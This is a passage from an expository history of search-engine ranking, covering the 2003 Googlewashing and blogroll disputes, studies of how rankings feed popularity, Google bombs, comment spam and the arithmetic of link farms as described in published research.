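The original meaning also did not vanish as completely as he claimed. Dickson (2003), in *Re: The Second Superpower*, quotes long passages of Moore's essay to criticize it. Moore calls the worldwide peace campaign the "beautiful but deeply agitated face" of the second superpower. He widens the phrase to cover movements for human rights, health and the environment, and adds an argument about internet-based democracy. A reader who clicked on the first result would still have learned that the phrase was connected to opposition to the war.

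Other critics doubted that the ranking mattered. Kelsey (2003), in *Googlewashing*, checked a tool from Overture, a search advertising company, and found that nobody had searched for the phrase on its network in February. Kelsey added that it was easy to reach the top ten for a phrase with 107,000 results, and that changing the meaning of "peanut butter" would be more impressive. The point about competition is stronger, because if few pages compete for a phrase, dominating its results shows little about what webloggers could do to an ordinary word. The February figure covers less than two weeks after Tyler's article and none of the time after Moore's essay.

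Moore's essay also had less competition than it might have. *Google and Blogs* (2003) quotes Winer's point that the *Times* kept its archive behind a paywall, where Google couldn't read it. Gregorio (2003), in *NY Times, Google And Blogs*, pointed to the newspaper's robots.txt file, which apparently hadn't changed in almost a year. These restrictions explain why *Times* articles ranked poorly in Google, but not why Moore's essay outranked the peace groups, which had good reason to let crawlers in.

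Geoffrey Nunberg, a linguist at Stanford, writes in *As Google Goes, So Goes the Nation* (*Times*, May 18, 2003) that a high ranking seems to confer "ownership" of a phrase. He also writes that rankings on specialized topics give too much weight to activists and enthusiasts, and compares this to a United Nations that lets the Swiss rule on watchmaking and the Japanese on whaling.

Nunberg's two examples differ because the Swiss know a lot about watches, whereas the Japanese had a stake in whaling. Enthusiasts can be the best-informed voters or the most biased, and counting their links doesn't show which. In the fan-site study, enthusiasts' links were a good guide to what experts thought. A group's links cause trouble when they decide the results for people outside the group, who meant something else by "Dave" or "Demosthenes".

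### Brandt's letter against blogrolls

In April 2003 Daniel Brandt wrote an open letter asking Winer to take down his blogroll, arguing that blogrolling among A-list webloggers was "seriously skewing the Web". Salon's *Meet Mr. Anti-Google* (2002) had profiled Brandt the previous August as a webmaster in San Antonio who considered PageRank "undemocratic".

Maciej Cegłowski answered Brandt in *Blogs And Google* (2003), on his weblog Idle Words. He agreed that blogrolls exaggerated the relevance of A-list weblogs compared with other sources, but rejected the idea that the Web was being skewed. Blogrolls are part of the Web, he argued, and if PageRank ranked pages badly because of them, that was a problem for Google. He compared Brandt's complaint to saying that teenagers skew the language by making up slang.

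Cegłowski thought that asking people to change their behaviour to suit an algorithm was "exactly wrong". Webloggers kept blogrolls because they were useful, and the lists contained a lot of information about how sites were related. They were also easy to detect, since few other things on the Web were very long lists of links, mostly to home pages. He expected Google to start treating blogrolls differently, and thought a rival might if Google didn't.

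The last point is the weakest, because it relies on users noticing that their results could be better. Someone who finds a mediocre page about a rare disease may never learn that a better one exists. But Cegłowski was right that Google should act, since it could have discounted every blogroll at once. If Winer had removed his, his readers would have lost something useful and the rankings would barely have changed, and Brandt could not realistically have persuaded all the other webloggers to remove theirs.

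### The "blog noise" dispute

Around May 9, 2003, Orlowski reported that Google would soon fix its "blog noise problem" by moving weblogs from its main results to a separate search. Sells Brothers' *blog noise?!* (2003) repeats the story's claim that weblogs made up only 0.03% of the web. It also quotes Gary Stock, whom Orlowski describes as a search engine expert. Stock said that Google's designers had expected technicians at one university to link to the best papers from another, not "a clique, a small group of people writing about each other constantly".

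The story was based on a Reuters report about Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. beSpacific's *Google to Launch Blog Search Tool* quotes the relevant statement: "Soon the company will also offer a service for searching Web logs". As McIntosh pointed out in the *Guardian*, neither Schmidt nor Reuters had said that Google would remove weblogs from anything. Orlowski had written that it wasn't clear whether weblogs would be removed, "but precedent suggests they will be".

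The precedent was Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web. Jones (2003), in *Google and the Blog Noise Problem*, explains that Google had bought an archive of Usenet messages from Deja.com and made it searchable under a separate "groups" tab. This was a poor comparison because the messages came from outside the web, so Google had added them without removing anything from its web results. The Register had published better evidence the previous October, when Cutts said that Google would ideally have "one place to search", without separate tabs for the web, Usenet and news.

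The qualification disappeared as the story spread. On May 12, Skyshadow (2003), in *Google To Create "Blog" Search; Potentially Remove From Main*, told readers of the technology site Slashdot that Google "has announced" the removal. The site added a note below the post mentioning reports to the contrary. One reader quoted a denial by Evan Williams of Blogger, which Google now owned. Williams wrote that as far as he knew, Orlowski was wrong. He doubted that Google would have begun crawling weblogs more often if it had found that they made its results worse.

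The discussion under Skyshadow's post is more informative than the rumour, because people described their own searches. One had looked up a rare disease that a friend might have, and the first result was a weblog about somebody's aunt. Another noticed that Radio UserLand, a weblog program, came fifth for "radio" among about 40 million results. A search of weblogs alone found 3,260 pages that linked to it, so its position probably owed much to webloggers linking to the software they used.

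Others had found weblogs useful, especially for technical problems. One weblogger had posted instructions for repairing Windows 2000 after a CD-writing program damaged it, and people were still thanking him two years later. Someone else complained that discussion forums were a worse nuisance than weblogs. *Register to Fix Orlowski Noise Problem?* adds that webloggers tend to point to sources they find useful, so even a weblog that isn't the best source may lead to it.

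These people chose to comment on a story about weblogs, so we can't tell from their examples which experience was more common. Tim Bray, by contrast, went through the records of searches that had brought people to his weblog, ongoing (2003), since he launched it in late February. Of just under 3,000 visits from Google, he found only a few that had probably disappointed the visitor. But it's impossible to tell from search terms alone whether a visitor was satisfied, and Bray himself wasn't sure how representative his site was.

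Removing weblogs would have been difficult in any case, because nobody had a clear definition of one. A Slashdot reader suggested identifying them by a combination of clues, such as frequent updates, many dates on the page, the words "posted by", and links to and from other weblogs. That description fitted Slashdot quite well, and another reader replied that it would fit the news pages of many software projects.

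### What Google did

Google launched Blog Search in September 2005, more than two years after Schmidt mentioned a service of this kind. Search Engine Watch's *Google Launches Industrial Strength Blog Search* (2005) explains how it worked. Most weblog programs produced a feed, a file of recent entries in a standard format, and many notified a public service whenever somebody added an entry. Google watched for these notifications and fetched the feeds almost immediately. It avoided the problem of defining a weblog by counting any regularly updated site with a feed as one, even if few people would have called it a weblog. If a feed contained only excerpts, Google indexed only those. Blog Search had its own ranking method, which borrowed a lot from web search.

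The new service was mainly for people who wanted to find weblogs. WisBlawg's *Google Launches Blog Search* (2005) quotes Google's explanation, which stressed that results would update faster than in a standard web search and that users could search by date more accurately. Google also kept weblogs in its main search engine, and *Google launches blog search engine* (2005) reports that it was still indexing millions of them. Reuters and Orlowski had both been right that a separate search was coming, but Orlowski had added that weblogs would be removed from the main results, which had not happened.

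Google may have reduced the weight of blogrolls without announcing it, as Cegłowski expected, but outsiders had no easy way to tell. The nofollow mark, announced in 2005, let website owners ask search engines not to count particular links, but its main purpose was to deter spam in weblog comments.

### Whether webloggers were gaming the system

Orlowski wrote that a tiny group was "gaming" Google. His evidence was that Moore's supporters knew each other, that many belonged to the same mailing list on "emergent democracy", and that they linked to each other's work. One would expect the same of any group with a shared interest. He did not produce a message asking for links to raise the essay's ranking, and Moore had said that the essay wasn't "really ready for much exposure".

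Most of the links in this dispute would have existed even if no search engine had counted them. Cegłowski kept his blogroll to point readers to sites he enjoyed, and others kept theirs for their own convenience. Trackback's designers gave every entry its own page so that people could follow a conversation between weblogs, and the empty pages in Google's results were an accident that embarrassed everyone involved. The failure was therefore mainly a case of structural divergence. Links among weblogs could distort rankings, as the arithmetic implies and even webloggers such as Cegłowski and Winer accepted. How often they did so is unknown, and the claim that a dozen or so people erased a meaning rests on one reporter's guess about one search.

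"Mainly" is still the right word, because webloggers knew by 2002 that their links affected Google, and that knowledge could change what they did. Froomkin had not created his trackback pages to attract searchers, but once they did, he had a reason to keep them. Other webloggers went further and made Google bombs, coordinated links with the same anchor text. These links worked the same way as the links to Moore's essay, but the bombers would have had no reason to make them without Google.

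## How a high ranking earns more links

People who wrote web pages used Google, found the pages near the top of the results, and linked to some of them. Those links raised the pages' scores, which helped keep them near the top, where the next writer would find them. Frieze and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*, call this loop a "virtuous circle of limelight" and add that it can be brutal to new pages.

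The loop can operate even when everyone links honestly. Suppose someone finds a page about beekeeping at the top of Google's results, likes it and links to it. If Google had put a different page first, that person might have linked to that one instead. So the link, though sincere, would fail the rough test of whether it would exist if no search engine counted links. The loop is a case of structural divergence, in which links come to reflect a page's past ranking as well as its quality.

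### Shirky's power law

A similar loop can run without a search engine. In February 2003, Clay Shirky, who wrote about the social side of the internet, argued in *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality* that a few weblogs would get most of the links even if nobody intended it. He was answering people who blamed the rise of the A-list on webloggers selling out.

His data covered 433 weblogs. The top two, InstaPundit and Andrew Sullivan, had 5% of the inbound links, the top dozen had 20%, and the top 50 had half. The average was 31 links, but the weblog in the middle of the ranking had only 15, and about two-thirds of the weblogs were below average.

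Shirky called this roughly a power law. In the simplest version, a weblog's links are proportional to 1/N, where N is its rank, so second place gets half as many as first and tenth place gets a tenth. The links in his own data were spread much more evenly than a strict 1/N curve, which would give the top two weblogs 23% of the links, the top dozen 47% and the top 50 68%. He allowed for other slopes, but a slope that matches the top dozen's share would give the top 50 only about 40% of the links, and they had half.

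Marks, in *Power Laws, Blogs, Newspapers and Movies*, complained that Shirky's charts made it hard to check his claim of a power law. A power law is easiest to recognize as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Three-Toed Sloth's *Reminder* (2010) states that, as of 2004, links to weblogs definitely did not follow a power law. It concedes that Shirky's broader argument may need only a very lopsided distribution, which his data certainly had.

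Shirky explained the lopsidedness with three imaginary readers. Alice picks her favourite weblogs on her own. Bob is slightly more likely to pick the ones Alice picked, and Carmen is even more likely to pick the ones both of them picked. In the standard model of this process, called preferential attachment, a page's chance of getting the next link is proportional to the number of links it already has.

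If two equally good weblogs, A and B, start with one link each, and each one's chance of getting the next link equals its share of the links so far, the first new link is equally likely to go to either. If it goes to A, then A has two of the three links and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. If A gets that one too, its chance rises to 3/4. After 98 new links, A is equally likely to have any number of links from 1 to 99. In about half of cases, one weblog ends up with at least three times as many links as the other, only because of who linked first.

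The basic model also gives more links to older pages regardless of their quality. *Evolution of page popularity under random web graph models* (2006) criticizes it for this and proposes a version in which quality matters too.

Shirky thought the inequality among weblogs was "mostly fair". Anyone could start a weblog for free, and a star who stopped writing would soon disappear. No clear line separated the A-list from the weblogs just below it. He also argued that the stars owed their position to hundreds of people who had chosen to link to them, and that this approval "would be hard to fake".

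The last argument is weaker than it looks. If later linkers followed earlier ones, hundreds of links do not represent hundreds of independent judgments, and link analysis relied on that independence to treat links as evidence of quality. Shirky had no doubt that some webloggers were as talented as the stars but had far less traffic, and he expected the problem to get worse.

### Who gained the new links

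Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for the same process on the wider web. They downloaded 154 websites listed in the Open Directory, a catalogue of the web, and downloaded them again seven months later. Each download contained 4.6 to 5 million pages. The two downloads had 7.8 million pages in common, including pages that these sites linked to.

They sorted the pages into ten equal groups by the number of inbound links in the first download. The top two groups, 20% of the pages, gained 8 million links, over 70% of all the new ones. The bottom 60% gained virtually none. PageRank is a share of a fixed total, so as pages in the top 30% gained PageRank, many of those lower down lost it.

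These numbers show that popular pages got most of the new links, but not that the most popular pages grew at the fastest rate. Pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles grew faster, relative to the links they already had, than pages in the top 20%. The count also apparently included links between pages of the same site, many of which just help visitors navigate. And the bottom 60% may have included many pages that didn't deserve links.

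Cho and Roy acknowledged that they couldn't tell from the data how much of the pattern came from search engines, because they couldn't stop people from using search engines. They compared two models instead.

In the first model, people only follow links, and a page gets visits in proportion to its popularity, the share of web users who like it. Each visitor is equally likely to be any web user, and a page's quality is the fixed share of people who like it once they discover it. Popularity follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first because few people see the page, then quickly, then slowly again when most people know it. Google's audience followed a curve of this shape, staying small until mid-2000 and levelling off at about 30% of web users in early 2003. But Google is only one site, and Cho and Roy chose the model's parameters to fit its curve.

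In the second model, people find pages only through a search engine that always returns the same list, ordered by popularity. AltaVista click records suggested that visits to a result are proportional to its rank to the power −3/2, so the fourth result gets an eighth as many visits as the first. On the web as a whole, a page's rank was proportional to its PageRank to the power −3/2. Visits are therefore proportional to popularity, as measured by PageRank, to the power 9/4. If 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the first gets nine times as many visits in the link-following model and 140 times as many in the search model.

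Cho and Roy then considered a new page that everyone who sees it will like, but that only one of 100 million users likes at first. The page became popular within 25 time units when users followed links, and after 1,650 when they used search engines. Cho and Roy wrote that a page that would take one year to become popular without search engines would take 66 years with them.

That ratio is the paper's best-known result, but it depends heavily on how obscure the page is at the start. The first row of this table comes from Cho and Roy, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

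| Users who like the page at first, out of 100 million | Time when people follow links | Time when people search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1,650 |
| 10 | 23 | 93 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 |

With 100 admirers at the start, the page becomes popular four times faster through search than through links. The model therefore implies that search hides a page that almost nobody knows, then makes it popular very quickly once it has enough links to appear near the top. A new page by an A-list weblogger would start with a large advantage over an equally good page by a stranger.

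### Estimating quality from growth

If links record both quality and exposure, a search engine could try to separate the two. Cho, Roy and Adams (2005), in *Page Quality*, proposed to do this by looking at how fast a page gains links. An earlier version of the paper, *Page Quality* by Cho and Adams, defines quality as the chance that a user who discovers a page will like it enough to link to it. Popularity is then awareness times quality:

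P = A × Q

Here P is the page's popularity, meaning the share of users who like it, A is the share who have seen it, and Q is its quality. A page of quality 0.2 seen by half of all users has a popularity of 0.10, while a page of quality 0.8 seen by 5% has a popularity of 0.04. A ranking by popularity therefore puts the worse page first.

In the link-following model, popularity grows according to this formula:

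P(t) = Q / (1 + (Q/P₀ − 1) × e^(−(r/n)Qt))

P₀ is the page's popularity when it was created, t is time, n is the number of web users, and r sets how many visits a page gets for a given popularity. As t grows, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and P approaches Q. Popularity therefore measures quality well for old pages that everyone has had a chance to see, but poorly for new pages.

To estimate Q earlier, start with the page's visitors. It gets r × P visits per unit of time. A share 1 − A of those come from people who haven't seen the page before, and a share Q of these people will like it. Dividing by n turns this into the growth of popularity, (r/n) × P × (1 − A) × Q. Since A × Q = P, this equals (r/n) × P × (Q − P), and rearranging gives:

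Q = (n/r) × (growth of P)/P + P

The first term is large for a good new page and shrinks as people get to know it, while the second rises to replace it. If r/n is 1, a page with a popularity of 0.01 that grows by 0.0079 per unit of time has an estimated quality of 0.80. A page with a popularity of 0.19 that grows by 0.0019 has an estimated quality of only 0.20, though it is 19 times as popular.

Cho and Adams tested the idea on four downloads of 154 sites, made between December 2002 and June 2003. They measured popularity by PageRank, estimated each page's quality from the first three downloads, and checked how well the estimate predicted its PageRank in the fourth. Among pages whose PageRank had changed by more than 5%, the average error was 32%, compared with 78% for a prediction that PageRank would stay the same.

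This is a decent forecast of PageRank but weak evidence about quality, because the loop would affect future PageRank too. Cho and Adams admit that they compared their estimate with the measure it was meant to replace, since they had no human ratings of the pages. They also chose the weight on the growth term because it gave the best result of the values they tried, which may have made the method look better than it is. Many pages' PageRank fell or fluctuated, which the model can't explain. For a page with very few links, one new link could be noise.

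A deeper problem is that the estimator divides growth by popularity, which assumes that visits are proportional to popularity. In the search model, visits are proportional to popularity to the power 9/4, so dividing by popularity removes too little of the popular pages' advantage. Of two little-known pages of equal quality, one with ten times the popularity would have a growth term about 18 times as large. The correction works best when people find pages by following links, but according to Cho and Roy, there is less bias to correct in that case.

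### Showing some new pages at random

Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, suggested giving unknown pages some exposure and letting users judge them. Their method leaves the top result unchanged. Each later position has a 90% chance of going to the next page in the normal ranking and a 10% chance of going to a random page that no monitored user has seen.

Most new pages aren't very good, so each of these slots usually shows users a worse page than they would otherwise see. Pandey and colleagues measured this tradeoff by the average quality of the pages that people visit over a long period. In their simulated community of 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, showing a few new pages raised this average substantially, because the good ones became known sooner and stayed popular for as long as they existed. The benefit disappeared when the average page got 1,000 visits a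 day, because users then found the good pages anyway.

They also tried a simpler version on real people. They set up a site with several thousand jokes and quotations, and 962 volunteers used it over 45 days. Half saw the jokes in order of popularity, while the other half saw new jokes inserted just below 20th place. The share of votes that rated a joke funny was about 60% higher in the second group.

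A joke takes a few seconds to judge, and the people who supplied these jokes weren't competing for visitors. On the web, reserving a place for unseen pages would reward anyone who could produce a lot of them. The 72-hour boost that Tabke described in 2003 also gave new pages a chance to be seen, but it went to whoever published most often.

Pandey and colleagues add that even the owner of the most popular search engine couldn't run a clean experiment on the real web. The first ranking it tried would change which pages people visited and linked to, and those links would remain when it tried the next one.

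### Why traffic was more even than the models predicted

In 2003 Matthew Hindman, Kostas Tsioutsiouliklis and Judy Johnson coined the word "Googlearchy" for the fear that search engines would entrench the most heavily linked sites. Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, tested this fear against web traffic. To their surprise, they concluded that search spread visitors more evenly than following links would. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006).

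They collected data on 28,164 sites, of which 26,124 came from Yahoo's random page service and 2,040 were among the most visited on the web. Yahoo also supplied the number of links from other sites to each site's main page. The traffic figures came from Alexa, a company that recorded which sites the users of its browser toolbar visited over three months.

Suppose one site has ten times as many inbound links as another. If people only followed links, it should get about ten times the traffic. If they only searched, and every search ranked the whole web, it should get 63 times the traffic by the estimates of Fortunato and colleagues, or 178 times by those of Cho and Roy. In these three cases, traffic is proportional to the number of links raised to an exponent of 1, 1.8 and 2.25 respectively. In the data, a site with ten times the links got less than ten times the traffic on average, and the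 preprint reports that no single exponent described the relation well.

Fortunato and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of queries. A real search ranks only the pages that match the query, which are usually a tiny part of the web. If one page in a thousand matches a query, the page that ranks 500th on the whole web has a 61% chance of coming first whenever it matches, because that is the chance that none of the 499 pages above it also match. It therefore gets almost as many clicks from such queries as the most popular page on the web. A page competes with all the most popular pages at once only when the query is very broad.

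They took 200,000 queries from AltaVista's records and found that the number of pages matching a query ranged from one to tens of millions. They then simulated 4.5 million searches on a web of a million pages, varying the number of matches in the same way, and the result closely matched the Alexa data.

The simulation assumes that a page's popularity is unrelated to how many queries it matches. The traffic data don't isolate the effect of search, because Alexa counted all page views, including those of people who typed an address or followed a link. The baseline is also a model of link-following, since nobody had traffic data from a web without search engines. So the study is good evidence against the figures of 63 and 178, but weaker evidence that search itself made traffic more equal. Indiana University's *Researchers throttle notion of search engine dominance* goes too far in announcing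 that search engines "are not biased towards well-known Web sites", because sites with more links still got more traffic, though less than in proportion to their links.

The two results conflict only in part. Cho and Roy measured new links, while Fortunato and colleagues measured visits, so both sets of observations can be right. Their models disagree about the web as a whole, where the model by Fortunato and colleagues is more believable because it includes different queries and its predictions fit real traffic. But Cho and Roy noted that their model could represent a single query, such as "XML", where everyone sees the same list. For a broad query like that, or for "Dave", the pages already at the top may well stay there for a long time.

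The exponent also affects how long an early lead lasts. If every site turns the same share of visitors into links, an exponent above 1 makes a lead grow, and an exponent of 1 preserves it on average. An exponent below 1 makes the lead shrink, because a site with ten times the links gains less than ten times as many new ones. The evidence from Fortunato and colleagues suggests that a head start should usually fade across the web as a whole, but these studies did not measure how many links a visit from a search engine produced.

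### The Music Lab experiment

Separating popularity from quality properly would require running history several times with the same pages. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with songs in the Music Lab experiment, published in *Science* in 2006. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download if they liked them.

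The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. A song's share of the downloads in this group served as the measure of its quality. The others went into one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any difference between the worlds came from chance and from participants influencing each other.

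In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, like a page of search results. Downloads were more unequal in the worlds than in the independent group, and the songs' success was harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in the second version.

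Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the top five in quality had only a 50% chance of finishing among the top five in downloads.

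The column of songs resembles Cho and Roy's search model because everyone in a world saw the same list in order of popularity. The experiment confirms that such a list can turn early luck into lasting success, which the link studies could only infer. It doesn't show how large the effect was on the web. Varied queries would weaken it, but a list of millions of pages would strengthen it, because a page near the bottom would be much harder to find than the last of 48 songs. All the songs also started at the same time, so the experiment didn't test how a new song does against an established favourite.

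Participants saw the download counts as well as the order, so some may have chosen a song for its popularity rather than its position. Google users saw only the order, unless they had installed the toolbar that displayed PageRank. Any participant could also download a song, and did so privately, whereas only people with a website could link to a page. But if links behaved anything like downloads, a link count could still separate very good pages from very bad ones, while the order of the pages in between would depend a lot on who had found them first.

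## Links made to change the ranking

Webloggers mostly linked to each other for their own reasons, but other people made links only to change the ranking. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), by Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford, calls this spamming. Its list of link techniques includes posting links on other people's pages, exchanging links, building link farms, and setting up "honey pots", which are useful pages that attract honest links and pass their score to a page that wouldn't attract such links itself.

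### Google bombs

On April 6, 2001, Adam Mathes, a columnist for the web magazine über.nu, asked his readers, many of whom had weblogs, to link to his friend Andy Pressman's site with the anchor text "talentless hack". Byrne (2004) reports that within days Pressman's site came first in Google for those words and stayed there for at least eleven months.

Mathes called this Google bombing. He had noticed that Google sometimes returned a page for words that appeared only in the anchor text of links to it. Brin and Page had relied on strangers to describe pages well, but Mathes showed that strangers could also agree on a false description. He pointed out that a bomb needed links from many sites, because repeating the link on one page would do nothing.

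There was at least one Google bomb before this one, which Byrne calls the first. In September 2000 the online humour magazine Hugedisk used an obscene insult as the anchor text for a link to a shop that sold George W. Bush merchandise. The shop's lawyers put a stop to it.

The best-known Google bomb began in October 2003, when the weblogger George Johnston asked others to link the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on the White House site. By early December the biography was Google's first result for the phrase. *Newsday* reported that as few as 32 pages had made the link. That was probably enough because the biography already had a high PageRank and hardly any pages competed for the phrase. Other search engines had the same weakness. In September 2006 the biography still came first on Yahoo and MSN and second on Ask.com.

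The "miserable failure" link bomb probably did little harm, since most people who searched for the phrase had presumably heard about the joke. Link bombs mattered more when they targeted terms that people searched for in earnest. Before the 2006 US elections, left-wing webloggers coordinated links to neutral or negative articles about Republican candidates, so that the articles would rank higher in searches for the candidates' names.

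Link spam usually made results worse, but a coordinated campaign could also improve them. In 2004 an anti-Semitic site came first in Google for "Jew". Google explained that Jewish organizations mostly used the word "Jewish", and declined to remove the site. The writer Daniel Sieradski then asked people to link the word to Wikipedia's article on Jews, and their links displaced the site from first place. Those links existed only because of Google, so they fail the rough test for an honest link, but they moved a better page up.

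Byrne argues that Google bombs are more legitimate than link farms because a bomb works only if many individuals decide to join in. The difference is real, since a program can't produce 32 independent supporters. But the participants agreed on a joke or a political cause, so their links were very little evidence of whether Bush's biography was a good page.

Google at first left the bombs alone. It said it was reluctant to alter results by hand and that pranks did not affect the overall quality of its search. In January 2007 it changed its algorithm, and a search for "miserable failure" began to return mostly discussions of the bomb. Matt Cutts, by then head of Google's webspam team, said the bombs had never been a high priority. Google acted because more and more people assumed that the results expressed its own opinion.

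The practice continued after the change. In January 2009 a group of Bulgarian webloggers and forum users made their government's site the first result for the Bulgarian word for "failure". The site's robots.txt file mistakenly blocked crawlers, so Google had little information about it except the anchor text of links to it. In 2005 webloggers had linked to an Estonian political party's site using a word meaning "dismal", and the site still ranked first for that word in 2011.

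### Comment spam

A Google bomber had to persuade other people to add a link, but on a weblog that accepted comments, anyone could add one without asking. Spammers had already used guestbooks, pages where visitors to a site left messages, and in 2003 they turned to weblogs in large numbers. By that October, a weblogger named Jay Allen had released MT-Blacklist, a filter for weblogs that ran on Movable Type.

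Weblogs were good targets partly because the habits that had raised them in Google's results could also make a link from a weblog worth more than one from an ordinary personal page. In Davison (2005), *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, Gilad Mishne, David Carmel and Ronny Lempel describe how spammers wrote simple programs that visited weblogs at random and posted comments linking to the spammers' pages.

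In a sample of 1,024 comments on 50 weblog posts, classified by hand, 68% were spam. This is not an estimate for weblogs in general, because every post in the sample had both spam and honest comments. Including posts with no spam would have lowered the figure.

An email spammer has to persuade somebody to reply or click, but a comment spammer only needs a crawler to find the link, so the text can be anything. One comment in the sample quoted Douglas Adams on the ingenuity of complete fools and linked to a pharmacy. In another, the writer claimed that Google had sent her to the weblog when she was looking for plus-size lingerie. A third was clearly posted by a program, which had included its whole list of compliments instead of choosing one: "Cool|Nice|Rulezz".

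Spammers spent almost nothing on these links, and most of the burden fell on webloggers. Mishne and colleagues list the defences then in use, such as making visitors register or solve a puzzle, closing comments on old posts and banning links. Each defence also discouraged honest visitors. In 2005 the search engines offered the nofollow mark as another defence, but some webloggers objected that it would weaken honest links too.

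### The arithmetic of a link farm

Bombs and comment spam use score from pages that other people own. A link farm can use its own pages instead, because every page receives a base score of 0.15, of which it can pass on 0.1275.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much a farm can gain. Suppose a spammer wants to raise one target page and has k other pages, which they call boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Write t for the target's score, b for the score of each boosting page, and x for whatever links from outside the farm pass to the target. Each boosting page receives the base score and an equal share of what the target passes on:

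b = 0.15 + 0.85 × t/k

The target receives the base score, the outside contribution, and 85% of the score of every boosting page:

t = 0.15 + x + 0.85 × k × b

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

t = 0.15 + x + 0.1275k + 0.7225t

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives the result:

t = (0.15 + x + 0.1275k) / 0.2775

With 1,000 boosting pages and no outside links, the target scores 460. Dividing by 0.2775 is the same as multiplying by 3.6, so each outside link also counts 3.6 times as much as it would without the farm. This is because a random surfer on the target follows a link to a boosting page with probability 0.85, then follows that page's only link back with probability 0.85, so the chance of returning directly is 0.7225. Each arrival at the target therefore leads to an average of 3.6 visits before the surfer gets bored and jumps elsewhere.

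The link back from the target matters a great deal, as these scores for a farm with no outside links show.

| Boosting pages | Target's score without links back | Target's score with links back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 5.14 |
| 100 | 12.90 | 46.49 |
| 1,000 | 127.65 | 460.00 |

(The middle column assumes that the target's links all lead out of the farm and that nothing comes back.)

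Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that, for a given set of pages, the target's score is highest when the boosting pages link only to the target, the target links only to boosting pages, and every outside link the spammer can get points to the target.

The farm's 1,001 pages have a total score of 1,001, or an average of 1 per page, which is the same as the average for the web. But the farm moves 46% of that total to a single page. To reach a score of 460 without a farm, a page would need about 1,080 links from weblogs like those in the earlier invented example, which each had 40 links and a score of 20.

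Comment spam raises a page's score more when the page is the target of a farm. Suppose a program posts 10,000 comments on pages that each have a score of 2 and 40 links. Each spam link passes only 0.0425, but together they pass 425. If they point to the target of a farm, they add about 1,530 to the target's score.

### Farms that join forces

A lone farm wastes some of its score because its target has to link to something. In the example, the boosting pages end up with 541 of the farm's 1,001 points. Two spammers can avoid this waste if their targets link only to each other. With 1,000 boosting pages per spammer, each target scores 851 instead of 460, nearly as much as the 919 that one target would score with 2,000 boosting pages of its own.

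Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina extend this to ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. If every target links to every other, all ten gain, but unequally. By their formula, the smallest farm's target rises from 460 to about 4,150, while the largest farm's rises from about 4,600 to 5,200. If the targets instead form a ring, each linking only to the next, the largest farm's target drops to about 4,320. That farm's owner would do better to leave the ring, or to ask the other owners for payment in return for staying. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that such alliances existed, some for mutual benefit and others under a financial agreement.

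Honest sites could get much of this benefit too. In Davison's collection, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Carlos Castillo and Vicente López took a map of links among 310,486 Spanish websites and picked out 242 that a certification agency had listed for their quality. On a scale where 0 is the lowest-ranked site and 1 is the highest, the 242 sites had an average position of 0.77. When the researchers added links to their copy of the map so that each of the 242 linked to all the others, the average rose to 0.99. About ten such links per site were enough for 0.985.

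They also found that pages with a low PageRank gain most from linking together. A group that receives little PageRank from outside can multiply its score by almost 6.7, the same limit as for a group of weblogs. A group that already receives many links gains much less, because much of the score it passes to the rest of the web comes back anyway.

### Why real farms gained less

The formula applies only if the search engine counts every page in the farm, and the engine must find those pages first. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that one outside link to the target is enough to lead a crawler to all the boosting pages. Without such a link, the spammer can give each page its own domain name, because search engines crawl the lists of registered domains, but must then pay a registration fee for each page.

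The link farm that raises a page's score the most is also the easiest to recognize, because people don't normally make a thousand pages with exactly one link each, all to the same place. Dennis Fetterly and his colleagues at Microsoft looked for unusually large numbers of pages with exactly the same number of links, and found that the vast majority belonged to spam farms. Spammers could avoid detection by making their farms irregular, but this raised the score less.

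Some sites hid the links from readers. Baoning Wu and Brian Davison fetched 47,170 pages from the top results for 257 popular searches, sometimes identifying themselves as Google's crawler and sometimes as an ordinary browser. They estimated that 9% of the pages sent different content to the crawler and the browser. In a sample of these that they checked by hand, nearly a third appeared to be aimed at search rankings. Some pages sent the crawler extra links that human visitors wouldn't see, so those links could hardly be recommendations to readers.

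Byrne writes that link farms had been "highly ineffective" at influencing PageRank, because Google had learned to discount them. Nadav Eiron and colleagues found the opposite in 2004 when they calculated PageRank for a sample of 100 million pages. Eleven of the top 20 pages were pornographic, and all eleven ranked that high by collecting the base score of many other pages. Both claims may be true, since Eiron and colleagues used the plain formula that Brin and Page had published, while Google had its own undisclosed defences and also looked at the text. In that case, link farms could manipulate the published formula, but Google's results stayed usable because Google no longer relied on it.

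Defences against link farms had trouble distinguishing them from weblogs. One method looks for groups of pages whose total score is far greater than the score they receive from outside, which is true of any successful farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that such a group "could simply be weblogs frequently referencing each other".

### False identities

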